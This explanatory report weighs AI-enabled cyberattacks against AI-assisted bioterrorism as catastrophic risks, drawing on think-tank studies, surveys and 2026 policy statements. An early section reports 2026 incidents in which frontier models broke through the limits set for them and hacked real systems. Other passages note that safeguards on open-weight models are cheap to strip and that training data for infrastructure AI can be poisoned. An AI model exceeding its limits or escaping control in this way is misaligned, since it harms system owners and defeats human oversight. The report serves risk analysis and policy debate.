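# How security analysts rank cyber and biological misuse among catastrophic AI risks

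## What analysts compare when they rank the two threats

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is harm that people cause on purpose with the help of an AI system. Most misuse is small in scale, such as fraud or forged images, but security analysts concentrate on two kinds that could become catastrophic. In the cyber scenario, an AI system helps someone attack computer systems that a society depends on, such as those that run power grids, hospitals, banks and water supplies. In the biological scenario, an AI system helps someone make or spread a pathogen, which is a virus or other microbe that causes disease. Think tanks, governments and AI companies have disagreed since 2023 about which danger should come first in testing, regulation and spending.

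Misuse means harm that someone causes on purpose. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a briefing for policymakers, Andrew Reddie, Oliver Stephenson and Yong-Bee Lim distinguish it from accidents and from loss of control, in which an AI system acts beyond what people can steer or stop. Several incidents that came to light in July and August 2026 have made that distinction harder to maintain in the cyber domain. In each, frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) broke through the limits set for them and acted against real systems. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, took the incidents as proof that AI could hack autonomously from start to finish. If no person intended the harm, such a break-in is not misuse, but it is still evidence about misuse because a criminal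 or a hostile state could use the same capability.

### How security think tanks came to cyber and biology

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the risks into four categories and put malicious use first. Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an early attempt to do the same for security policymakers in *Catalyzing Crisis*, a primer published in June 2024. They thought that louder debates about harms AI already causes, such as bias and discrimination, and about human extinction were crowding out the risks that should most concern security officials.

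Drexel and Withers rank crises by the level of response they require. An emergency requires local crisis management, and a disaster requires regional crisis management. A catastrophe requires the highest levels of state response. Its effects are at first unmanageable or mismanaged, and it causes large losses of life or economic vitality. An existential event overwhelms every state and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilization.

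Cyber and biological misuse fit the catastrophic category for a fairly practical reason. CNAS pointed out that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of dangers the US government already treated as high priorities. A department that defends networks or works to prevent bioterrorism can take on the AI version of that problem without first deciding whether machines will one day escape human control.

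The primer also covered risks other than misuse, including financial meltdowns from AI trading and accidental exchanges of weapons set off by AI in military command systems. It traced AI catastrophes to four sources: new capabilities, technical failures, the integration of AI into complex systems, and the pressures under which companies and states develop it. CNAS (2024) named biosecurity, cybersecurity, military systems and critical infrastructure as high-risk domains when it announced the primer, but the primer's executive summary does not rank them. According to the introduction, the deep-learning systems of 2024 did not yet significantly alter catastrophic risk in any one domain, at least not in any obvious way. Analysts have had to revisit that judgement in later rankings.

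Events in 2026 have undercut that judgement for cyber. In April, the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong cyber abilities. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026) report in *The Next Mythos Moments* that major companies with early access warned that the model could undermine the security of critical US infrastructure. In June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a joint call to action. Uren (2026) writes in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that the agencies no longer think strong offensive capabilities can be limited to benign users.

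Security practitioners now widely agree that misuse is among the top threats from AI. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 practitioners in the United States for the Institute for Security and Technology between April and July 2026, and 72 percent placed "adversarial misuse" among the top three threats from AI to national security. But the survey listed AI-enabled biological and cyber weapons as examples within a single answer, so the figure doesn't show which of the two respondents considered the greater threat. The institute recruited through professional networks, which probably brought in more people who already took AI seriously.

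### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

US homeland security and intelligence agencies have long broken risk into three factors:

**Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence**

Threat covers the actors, their intentions and their capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses those actors could exploit, and consequence covers the resulting harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies the formula to cyber, biological, nuclear and military risks from AI, based on workshops with more than 300 participants.

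In cyber, the threat comes from attackers who already exist and want to do harm. AI adds capability by shortening the steps of an attack and reducing the money and expertise it needs. The vulnerability lies in ageing or neglected software and in people who can fall for a well-made message. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), identifies open-source developers, small and medium-sized businesses and local utilities as particularly exposed. The consequences of one intrusion can cascade. The NotPetya malware of 2017 spread automatically between connected systems and caused disruption far beyond its original target.

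Biological misuse has a different profile, with a threat factor that looks small on the historical record. After a 2026 workshop on biosecurity, the Center for Global Security Research at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (CGSR, 2026) noted that militaries and terrorists have almost never used biological agents, and described specialists as having a clearer sense of risk and danger than of existing threat. Capability may change, however, and CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that AI will speed up a fall in the barriers to bioterrorism that has already begun. Vulnerability here means how many people lack immunity and how slowly health authorities notice an outbreak. It can change greatly, as it did with polio, where vaccination cut the risk sharply although the virus still exists. The consequence factor has no obvious upper limit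 because the effects of a self-reproducing weapon may spread beyond the point of release, as the Hoover Institution's *Biosecurity Really* observes in a comparison with lost nuclear bombs.

Harvard's Belfer Center sees biological risk as increasingly combining nuclear and cyber traits, though it still treats biology as a separate kind of danger. One reading is that biological risk resembles nuclear risk in its possible death toll and cyber risk in how widely the means to cause harm are spreading.

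Threat and vulnerability together determine likelihood, the probability of a harmful event within a stated period. Consequence corresponds to severity, or how bad the event would be. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives expected harm. Tail risk is the share of expected harm that comes from very rare, very large events. Two dangers can have the same expected harm but very different tail risk if one causes frequent moderate losses and the other could cause a single disaster that may never happen.

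Multiplying the factors in this formula gives only a rough estimate. The Federation of American Scientists calls the formula a heuristic because the factors affect one another. Attackers adapt, and vulnerabilities shift as defenders respond. If a bank closes one hole, the intruder tries another bank, so reducing one vulnerability changes the threat elsewhere. The inputs are also weak. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, notes that there is little empirical evidence for judging catastrophic AI risk, so experts fall back on best guesses. *Dark Speculation* (2025) raises the deeper objection that nobody can list all the relevant events with frontier AI, let alone assign each a probability. An analyst who leaves out the worst scenario will get a confident but wrong estimate.

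### Uplift and marginal risk

Cyber and biological misuse both predate AI, so a ranking of AI risks has to isolate what AI adds. Uplift is how much more an attacker can do with an AI system than with the means already available, such as the internet. Suppose a man who wants to break into locked sheds can open one lock in ten after studying videos and library books. With a patient locksmith answering his questions about the lock in front of him, he can open six in ten. The uplift from the locksmith is the increase from one in ten to six in ten. Measuring from zero would overstate it by including what the man had already learned from the videos and books.

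Marginal risk is the risk that AI adds to what would exist without it. It depends on how many people attempt harm as well as how much AI helps each one. Suppose a locksmith helps thieves in a town, and the marginal risk is the number of extra thefts over a year. If there is only one thief, even a large uplift means only a few more thefts. If a hundred thieves are already at work and the locksmith makes each of them slightly better, the town may lose far more. Cyber misuse looks like the case with many thieves, while biological misuse looks like the case with very few, except that each success could be ruinous.

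Marginal risk can be written as the sum, over all scenarios, of *p′c′ − pc*, where *p* and *c* are a scenario's probability and harm without AI, and *p′* and *c′* are the same quantities with AI. Scenarios that only AI makes possible have *p* = 0. Effective defensive use of AI makes a scenario's term negative, so a model that helps both attackers and defenders can raise risk in one scenario and lower it in another.

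Much of the early argument over biology was about whether language models could give a malicious person any information that a search engine would not. Sceptics held that they could not. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, replies that receiving all the information in one synthesized answer is a stark qualitative difference from searching for the pieces and probably failing. His reply is fair, but it addresses only knowledge. A language model cannot do the physical work of a laboratory, and an attacker who understands more may still fail at that work.

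The baseline for measuring uplift also changes over time. Once anyone can download a capable open-weight model, that model becomes part of the baseline. The measured uplift from the next model is then smaller, even though the total danger from AI has grown. Two analysts can therefore report opposite findings about the same system if one compares it with the internet of 2022 and the other with last year's models.

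### Five yardsticks

Rankings of the two threats rest on five questions, though authors seldom ask all five at once.

Analysts compare how soon AI will give attackers an important advantage in each field. According to the 2026 warnings, cyber attackers already have this advantage or will very soon. For biology, analysts more often predict that barriers to misuse will fall. Work on the later threat may still need to start first, because some defences take years to build.

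Likelihood is the probability that an event of a stated size happens within a stated period, and it is where comparisons most easily go wrong. Cyberattacks happen constantly, but analysts cannot infer the odds of a catastrophic one from the record of ordinary ones. Very few biological attacks are on record, which supports a low estimate but also makes it uncertain.

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), in a taxonomy meant for a different kind of AI risk, divides how bad a harm is into severity and persistence. Severity is how many people are affected and how badly, and persistence is how hard the harm is to interrupt once it has started. Cyber harm is usually less persistent than biological harm, because an organization can disconnect from a network more cleanly than a city can cut itself off from an epidemic. When a worm called SQL Slammer crippled much of the internet in January 2003,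 the investment bank where Healey worked cut itself off from the internet for a week while staff patched the flaw, as he recalls in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (2026).

Analysts compare how well researchers can measure each threat before it causes harm. Testers can have a model attack a simulated network and count the systems it breaks into. No one can carry out a full biological attack as a test, so researchers rely on written questions and harmless laboratory tasks. In both domains, a model that scores well on tests may not perform as well in the real world.

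Preventability covers both stopping an attack and limiting the damage afterwards. In cyber, the main work is repeatedly finding and patching weaknesses in systems whose owners have very unequal resources. In biology, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported on a workshop whose participants described layers of defence, including monitoring, incident response and preparedness that reduces the consequences when prevention fails. They also complained that responsibility is scattered across agencies, jurisdictions and private firms. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026) calls for investment in AI-enabled disease surveillance, diagnostics and medical countermeasures. AI is part of the proposed defence in both domains, but respondents to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues worried about timing in each. They expected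 AI to favour cyber attackers before it favoured defenders, and feared that it would lower the barrier to chemical and biological misuse faster than defences could improve.

The table shows the answers that analysts most often assume. These answers need to be tested, and several are open to serious challenge.

| Yardstick | Cyber: common view, to be tested | Biology: common view, to be tested |
|---|---|---|
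| How soon | Already under way | Later, at an uncertain date |
| How likely | High for serious attacks, unclear for catastrophic ones | Low in any one year |
| How severe | Costly, usually recoverable, few direct deaths | Possibly millions of deaths, hard to stop |
| How measurable | Fairly well, through simulated networks and real incidents | Poorly, through indirect tests and few laboratory trials |
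| How preventable | Continual patching, with many weak points | Some points of control beforehand, little after release |

Much of the disagreement among analysts is about how much weight to give each row. An official who must protect hospitals this winter will give more weight to the row about time. Someone who cares most about the survival of large populations may let severity outweigh every other row, even when the probability is low, as long as it isn't negligible.

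### Deaths or money

How analysts define "catastrophic" can determine which threat ranks higher, before they estimate either risk. CNAS counted large losses of life or of economic vitality, so both threats can qualify. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, in their question about the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, set the threshold at more than 10 million deaths before 2050. Few cyber scenarios reach that number, because cyberattacks mostly kill indirectly, such as by cutting off a hospital's records or a city's power. A threshold in dollars makes it easier for cyberattacks to qualify. An attack that paralyses companies on several continents can meet it without killing anyone, while a small biological attack that kills dozens may fall short.

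An analyst could convert deaths into money and add them to the other losses, but the result would then depend heavily on the value assigned to a life. The response-based scale in *Catalyzing Crisis* avoids this conversion by rating events by whether the state can cope. However, coping is harder to measure than deaths or dollars, and a rich country may cope with an attack that would overwhelm a poor one. Legislators face the same choice of measure when they set a minimum level of harm in law.

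## The case for putting biology first

Analysts who measure catastrophe in deaths usually rank biological misuse above cyber misuse. They argue that because a pathogen copies itself, the attacker's own effort doesn't limit the harm, which at worst could set back civilization as a whole. The main barrier has been that few people have the expertise to cause such harm, but AI systems are starting to supply that expertise. These analysts conclude that even a small probability of such an event outweighs a steady run of smaller harms, including most cyberattacks. Their claims about pathogens are hard to dispute because they rest on biology and history, but their claims about AI and probability depend on judgements about people who have not yet acted.

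### Harm that outgrows the attacker's effort

A ransomware gang that wants to attack twice as many hospitals generally has to do more work, even with good tools. Someone who releases a contagious pathogen does the work once, and the people it infects spread it further. If each case leads to two more, a single case produces about a thousand new ones in the tenth round of infection and about a million in the twentieth. The growth slows only when people become immune, avoid one another or get effective treatment.

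*Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise built around this kind of growth. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, ran it with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Senior leaders responded to a fictional pandemic that began when an extremist group used AI to engineer a virus. The virus infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million, or about 7 percent of them. O'Prey and Teran, who co-wrote the report, call the scenario plausible and want near-term action against it. The death toll was written into the scenario, so it isn't an estimate of what a real attack would do. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that backs NTI's work on catastrophic biological risk, supported the exercise.

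History gives better evidence of how bad a pandemic can be. *AI and the Evolution of Biological National Security Risks* (2024), from the think tank CNAS, gives an estimated toll of nearly 29 million deaths for COVID-19. The influenza of 1918 killed 1 to 2 percent of the world's population, equivalent to 70 to 150 million people today, and the Black Death killed about half of all Europeans within a few years. CNAS calls the destructive potential of biological catastrophes enormous "regardless of their likelihood". But these outbreaks were natural, so they don't prove that a person could make a disease that kills on this scale.

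Computer worms also copy themselves, so self-copying is not unique to biology. A 1989 paper already described worms that disguised themselves and replicated faster than anyone could delete them. The argument for biology therefore also relies on cyber damage being recoverable, which is less certain for an attack that cuts off power or water long enough for people to die.

### Who might attack, and what has held them back

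Governments have built the largest biological weapons programmes, above all the Soviet Union's, and the US State Department is concerned about the possible capabilities of North Korea, Iran, Russia and China. CNAS nevertheless thinks states are unlikely to launch large-scale biological attacks in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise. The contagiousness that makes a pathogen potentially catastrophic also makes it a poor weapon for a state, since it may infect the state's own soldiers and civilians.

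That leaves people who don't care about such consequences or who want them. CNAS finds that lone attackers, terrorists and apocalyptic groups have repeatedly attempted biological attacks, with limited success because the weapons are hard to build and use. The think tank's most pressing worry about AI is that it may soon help such people obtain dangerous agents faster. In testimony to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, Jeff Alstott, a former National Security Council official then at the research institute RAND, spoke of "fairly recent close-ish calls" in which non-state actors tried to use biological weapons on a strategic scale. The evidence for his statement is classified, so outsiders can't judge how close those attempts came to succeeding.

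Experts disagree about how hard it was to carry out a biological attack even before AI. The less worried point out that building, storing and spreading a biological weapon involves many steps that can fail, and that no major attack has occurred in recent decades despite constant warnings. The more worried cite experiments in which scientists built viruses with apparent ease from commercially available materials, though the success of trained scientists is weak evidence of what a novice could do. The absence of major attacks may mean that the task is too hard or that hardly anyone has wanted to do it, and AI would matter far more in the first case.

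CNAS also considers how AI could renew states' interest in using biological weapons, by making them precise enough to spare the attacker's own side. CNAS calls such capabilities speculative and doubts whether scientists can overcome all the technical obstacles.

### How far AI lowers the barrier

In August 2024, CNAS judged that AI had so far had only a marginal effect on biological risk. It was concerned about where the tools were heading, especially their growing ability to help users work out why an experiment had failed. Such know-how normally comes from years of lab work and is hard to find in a textbook. CNAS was also concerned about cloud laboratories, companies that run experiments for customers, because outsourcing can make up for some of the skill an attacker lacks. It found that most, but not all, of these companies screen orders for malicious activity.

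Later publications use stronger language. O'Prey and Teran conclude that AI tools for biology are making weapons easier to develop and increasing the maximum possible harm. NTI's review of the field in spring 2026 found steady, incremental progress in these tools, and found that coding assistants make computational biology easier to enter. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense*, published in July 2026, states that language models "now provide meaningful technical guidance" throughout the work of engineering a pathogen. Policy writers had thus moved from "marginal" to "meaningful" within two years, but the change in wording doesn't show how many more people could use such guidance to complete a weapon.

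The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* (2026) separates two effects that commentators often conflate. The more immediate effect is that general-purpose models help inexperienced people search the literature, reason through procedures and solve problems. This raises the probability of an attack, because more people might succeed. The graver effect, mostly further off, is that specialized tools could help someone design a pathogen worse than any found in nature. This would make an attack more severe, but the tools would mainly help people who already have considerable skill. An analyst who imagines a beginner with such a pathogen is assuming that AI will provide both kinds of help at once.

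The Belfer Center paper comes close to putting biology first. Its introduction describes an individual with minimal training, "only determination and technology", creating a plague or famine, and says this is closer than policymakers assume. Its executive summary is more cautious, saying that the need for laboratories, trained staff, specialized equipment and experimental testing is still a barrier to misuse, although a weakening one. Willis, Narayanan and their co-authors at RAND similarly wrote in 2024 that new knowledge is not enough without the physical means to put it into practice. The cautious version is better supported, but it still gives grounds for concern, because a barrier that stops most people may not stop everyone when more people try.

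### Where catalogues of catastrophe put cyber

Official lists of global catastrophes seem to support putting biology first, since they nearly always include pandemics and seldom include cyberattacks. RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* covers AI, asteroid and comet impacts, climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes, but has no separate chapter on cyberattacks. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) prepared it for the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) after the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 required a study of such risks.

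Congress did not exclude cyber from the Act, now in Title 6 (Domestic Security) of the U.S. Code, which presents its list of threats as "examples". The list includes the five other hazards and ends with deliberate or accidental threats from "emerging technologies", without mentioning AI or cyberattack. Under the Act's definition, a threat can qualify by causing the systemic failure or destruction of critical infrastructure, which the worst cyber scenarios involve. Congress also asked for a comprehensive list of potential threats, including very unlikely ones, and for plans in case several levels of infrastructure are destroyed or go offline for a long time.

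The scope narrowed later, when Homeland Security and FEMA asked for a study focused on the six hazards and Willis and colleagues took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology. They covered synthetic biology under pandemics, so deliberate pandemics appear in both the pandemic and AI chapters. Cyber has no chapter because of how officials and researchers divided up the work, not because anyone had compared the two threats and found cyber less dangerous.

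In the AI chapter, Willis and colleagues treat AI as an amplifier of other dangers, since it has no physical effect of its own. They discuss cyber mainly as a weakness of AI built into power grids, power plants and water treatment. For example, an attacker might corrupt the data such a system learns from so that it no longer detects intrusions. The chapter gives much less attention to AI as the attacker's tool, the subject of the 2026 warnings. They argue that whether disruption of infrastructure would grow into a global catastrophe depends on how weak and how connected the systems are, rather than on revolutionary capabilities that AI brings.

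RAND's researchers are no more definite about biology. They think AI could make a deliberate pandemic more likely, but they found little evidence for assessing the risk of an engineered one. Across all the hazards that AI might amplify, they saw "simply inadequate evidence" that it would lead to global catastrophe within the period they studied. One definition they use requires at least 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, so a cyberattack could qualify on economic damage alone. RAND does study cyber catastrophe, but separately from its assessment of global catastrophes. Its page on Henry H. Willis, the assessment's first author, lists a 2025 study called *Insuring Catastrophic Cyber Risk*.

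RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a much stricter test. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, its first author, Michael Vermeer, explains that he and two colleagues, an engineer and a mathematician, began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove it. They examined nuclear war, pathogens and climate change because people commonly see these as existential risks. They did not include a cyberattack scenario.

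The team concluded that nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but that a pandemic was a plausible extinction threat, although one that would be very hard to bring about. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The main obstacle to extinction would be communities that isolated themselves.

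This finding supports the claim that biology could do more harm in the worst case, but it is weak evidence about misuse. Vermeer's team asked whether an AI system could succeed if it set out to exterminate humanity, not whether AI could help a terrorist. They also considered only complete extinction and disregarded societal collapse, which is the most likely result of a severe cyber scenario. Cyberattacks may even be part of the scenarios they did study. According to Vermeer, one of the four capabilities that AI would need is control over key physical systems such as missile launches or chemical plants, and hacking is an obvious way to get that control.

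### From worst possible to first priority

Severity alone can't settle the ranking. Vermeer's team judged ordinary climate change survivable, but found that industrial production of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make the Earth uninhabitable. If security analysts set priorities only by the worst possible outcome, they would put AI-assisted production of those gases beside engineered pathogens at the top of the agenda. They don't, presumably because it would require an enormous industrial effort and no known group is pursuing it. They are already weighing probability, and they have to weigh it for biology as well.

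This comparison counts only marginal risk, so it excludes natural pandemics and ordinary accidents in the laboratories of well-intentioned scientists. CNAS thinks policymakers have historically underrated the danger of such accidents. Pandemics and accidents are both reasons to spend money on biosecurity, but they don't show that AI misuse is the part of biological risk that most needs attention.

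Some invented numbers show how much depends on the probability. Suppose a deliberate pandemic would kill 60 million people, as in the NTI exercise:

| Yearly probability added by AI | Expected extra deaths per year |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 600 |
| 1 in 10 million | 6 |

Suppose that AI-assisted cyberattacks cause 500 extra deaths a year, mostly through disrupted hospitals. Biology then ranks above cyber only if AI adds more than 1 in 120,000 to the yearly probability of the pandemic.

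The main strength of the case for biology is its low threshold. Supporters need to believe only that AI raises the chance of an attack by a tiny amount, not that an attack is likely. But the threshold lies in a range where nobody has good data. Willis and colleagues write that nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood that a person, group or country will start an attack. Two experts could read the same evidence and put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10 million, which would lead them to opposite rankings.

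Critics object that this reasoning can justify any priority at all. If an analyst may multiply a tiny, unverifiable probability by an enormous loss, the top priority goes to whoever imagines the largest loss. In the extreme version, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger threatens a harm so vast that handing over your wallet seems rational, however little you believe him. If you hesitate, he makes the threat bigger. Seth Baum and Anthony Barrett, in work featured on Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Risk & Decision Analysis* page, name possibly infinite severity and the lack of historical precedent among the basic difficulties of analysing global catastrophes. The objection is also practical, because some catastrophes are already happening, such as hospitals losing their computer systems to ransomware. Willis and colleagues quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer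 Milan Ćirković, who thought it would be perverse if studying possible catastrophes drew attention away from actual ones.

Supporters of putting biology first can answer that their case differs from Pascal's mugging. The loss is huge but finite, and disease has caused losses on that scale before. People have tried to carry out biological attacks, so the analyst isn't inventing the motive. The route from cause to harm is well understood, and analysts can study each stage, including how much AI helps, whereas they have no way to investigate the mugger's threat.

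This answer shows that the fear of biology is not arbitrary, but it does not supply the missing probability. Past pandemics are evidence about severity and past plots are evidence about motive, but neither establishes how often a plot would now end in a pandemic, or how much AI changes that. In a 2017 paper, Barrett suggests one way forward, which is to value research by how much it could improve decisions about catastrophic risk. On that approach, when the ranking depends on an unknown probability, funding should go first to narrowing the estimate of that probability.

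The Belfer Center warns that weak regulation could permit catastrophic misuse, while excessive regulation could slow medical innovation. CNAS responded to uncertainty about the risk by basing its proposals on the evidence available in 2024. It called for stronger screening by companies that supply synthetic genes or run experiments for others, and for regular tests of what AI models can do in biology. It would introduce its most restrictive proposal, licences for a narrow set of biological design tools, only once potentially catastrophic capabilities begin to appear. The Belfer Center would go further now by requiring screening of synthetic DNA orders and federal licences for sensitive laboratory equipment. Whether its more intrusive measures are justified depends on how quickly the remaining physical barriers are falling, and the paper indicates that they are falling but not how fast.

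## The case for putting cyber first

Analysts who put cyber first base their ranking on harm that is already happening, because nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophic biological attack. Criminals and states, many with years of practice, attack computer systems every day, and AI models can now do much of the skilled work. The software a model writes can do damage as soon as someone runs it, while a plan for a biological attack is useless without laboratory work. Time and money spent on cyber defence now should therefore, they argue, prevent more harm than the same amount spent defending against a biological attack that may never happen.

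Hardly anyone makes the full argument for putting cyber first. The think tanks that supply its premises either write about cyber alone or list it with biology without ranking them. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, comes closest to an explicit ranking. He calls the cyber risk present and treats the biological risk as a concern for later models.

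### No laboratory between plan and harm

AI companies have strong commercial reasons to make their models better at writing code, and the same skill helps people break into computers. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at the MIT FutureTech lab, explained the danger in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, a July 2026 article from the MIT Sloan School of Management. He said that most modern infrastructure depends on software, which gives attackers many possible targets. AI suits the work because it can help them find weak points and write the code to exploit them. He counts coding and hacking among the areas where AI is improving fastest.

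The article draws on a survey Slattery helped run, in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks for 2025 to 2030. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on a comparable scale. The experts gave a 12 percent probability of catastrophe from "AI-enabled weapons, cyberattacks, or other mass-harm capabilities", even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. That category combines cyberattacks with weapons, and a separate category for dangerous capabilities, also at 12 percent, includes help with building chemical or biological weapons. The survey therefore can't show that experts fear cyber more than biology, and Slattery's explanation supports putting cyber first more strongly than the 12 percent figure does.

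A model stripped of its safeguards gives a hacker something much closer to a finished tool than it gives someone planning a biological attack. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads research on AI and biotechnology at RAND, describes the biological side in an interview, *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (RAND, 2026). Her team tested several open-weight models and found that their capabilities were quite comparable to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. But she calls getting information out of a model "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack. The attacker still has to do the physical work, and faces technical, operational and motivational barriers along the way.

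This difference matters most for ordinary attacks. To black out a city, an attacker needs more than a program that exploits a software flaw. The attacker also has to reach the right network, understand the equipment it controls, and do enough damage that the operators can't quickly restore service. A catastrophic cyberattack may therefore also take many steps, although none of them requires a laboratory.

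### Attackers with motive and practice

Biological attackers are scarce. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that "most people don't want to do terrorism", and those who do rarely have the expertise and resources to build a biological weapon. Cybercrime, by contrast, is a business with a large workforce, so modest help for each attacker adds up. Slattery expects AI to help both existing hackers and people who previously couldn't hack. CSIS likewise describes attacks becoming more frequent as less skilled attackers get technical help from language models and sophisticated groups coordinate many AI agents, which are models that carry out a series of actions on their own, against targets around the world.

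Experienced attackers also have less need for new tools. In July 2025, the Federation of American Scientists brought fifty experts from universities, companies and government to a roundtable in Washington. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), says they broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative". Criminals and state-backed groups still relied on deceptive messages, stolen passwords and known software flaws because these methods worked. One participant said that bad actors make plenty of money without AI, and that rational people don't build new tools when the old ones work. The participants also thought that AI had not yet reshaped the offence-defence balance, meaning whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, and for how long.

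They did expect change, but much of what they expected does not suggest catastrophe. Several thought defenders would use AI to find and fix software flaws faster than attackers could keep up. Attackers would then turn to deceiving people with better fake messages, voices and videos. If they are right, AI will greatly increase fraud, which is costly and frequent but seldom threatens a whole society.

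The roundtable was less reassuring about AI agents. At the time, the best agents could complete software tasks that take about an hour, with 50 percent reliability. Participants warned that this limit did not make agents safe, since even short periods of autonomy might speed up an attack. They cited the Morris worm of 1988, a program with very simple autonomy that escaped control. The report, published in January 2026, six months after the meeting, included a note that agents had continued to improve rapidly.

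The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, paid for the cyber roundtable and report. A month earlier, it had also partnered with the Federation of American Scientists on a biology roundtable, which led to the federation's *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). The federation examined the two dangers in parallel, so its cyber report provides evidence for putting cyber first but does not endorse that order.

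### A deadline in months

The mid-2025 judgement did not last long. In its 2026 strategy for cyber defenders, CSIS concludes that frontier models can now do work that once required skilled human operators, and do it much faster and at much greater scale. It relies heavily on the examples of Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which found previously unknown software flaws and could exploit them. CSIS wants every organization that uses business software to strengthen its defences soon, "ideally in the next few months".

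The deadline is based on an estimate of how soon rivals will catch up. According to CSIS, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with similar cyber abilities or will have them in slightly less than a year. Until attackers have equivalent models, defenders with early access can search their own systems for flaws. After that, attackers can also find any flaws that haven't been fixed.

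CSIS is optimistic about the long run because AI can also monitor and repair networks. But the best results so far come from controlled settings and pilot projects, and few organizations have installed AI-enabled defences at scale. CSIS sees a significant risk that attackers will outpace defenders' old procedures during the transition. This supports making cyber an urgent but temporary priority. If AI-enabled defences spread widely, the case for putting cyber first would weaken, and officials would have to reconsider the ranking.

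CSIS supports the 30-day review of new frontier models in the executive order of June 2026. It does not argue that biology can wait, and it wants the reviewers to test whether the models can help with biological and nuclear weapons, as well as their hacking ability.

Some security experts think the alarm over Mythos went too far. One is Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook who now works for an AI security start-up. In a June 2026 interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026), he called Mythos probably the best model for finding bugs, and especially good at writing programs that exploit them, but not an "unbeatable cyber God". He thought Anthropic had encouraged the exaggeration by presenting the model as spectacularly better than all others, and that the available security tests were not very good. Stamos was campaigning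 against a government order that had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, so he had a reason to play down their uniqueness. Even if he is right, his point hardly weakens the case for hardening systems, because other models would be closer to matching Mythos and defenders would have less time.

Ben Buchanan, a former adviser to President Biden who now advises Anthropic, raises a different difficulty. In an interview reported by AlterNet, he said he would look at current models "not as cyber models, but as generally capable models" that can also do expert tasks in biology. On this view, hacking made headlines because it was where people first noticed a general improvement. A defender of the cyber-first position can accept this and reply that equal skill in both fields would do harm sooner through cyberattacks, which don't require laboratory work. That reply depends on the physical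 barriers to biological attacks remaining in place.

### Kratsios's ranking

Mythos immediately drew the US government's attention. Gordon Goldstein of the Council on Foreign Relations told the podcast Software Engineering Daily (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the major Wall Street banks to discuss the model. Goldstein said the government then felt compelled to assess new models, primarily for their ability to disrupt the financial system and critical infrastructure. He called biological and chemical weapons the most significant of the other areas to assess.

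Kratsios described a similar order in May 2026. In the Milken Institute's *A Conversation with White House Office of Science and Technology Policy Director Michael Kratsios*, he said that discussion over the previous month had focused on the cyber risk, "which obviously is here now". He added that future models "may be really good at things related to biological threats" or nuclear ones, and that the government needed to be able to test for all of them. He also saw an opportunity in Mythos, because government and companies could use it to find and patch their own weaknesses before adversaries found them.

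Michael Kratsios went further that summer in an interview with Luther Lowe of Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains start-ups. Y Combinator (2026) posted the recording on 18 August, with a chapter headed "Which AI Risks Are Overblown?" Summify's *Michael Kratsios*, an automatic summary of the interview, reports that he named cyber and biology as the two primary risks and called the biological alarm of 2021 and 2022 somewhat overblown. According to MindStudio's *The White House's Real AI Fears*, an article from a software vendor, his reason was that people had warned about AI-enabled biological weapons for years and the threat had not materialized. MindStudio also reports that he ranked cyber first, whereas Summify gives no order. Both report that he still wanted the government to build the means to test models for biological risk.

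He thinks the danger of biological misuse is real enough to justify preparation, but that events have not borne out the earlier warnings. We can calculate whether events could have borne them out by now.

### What five quiet years can show

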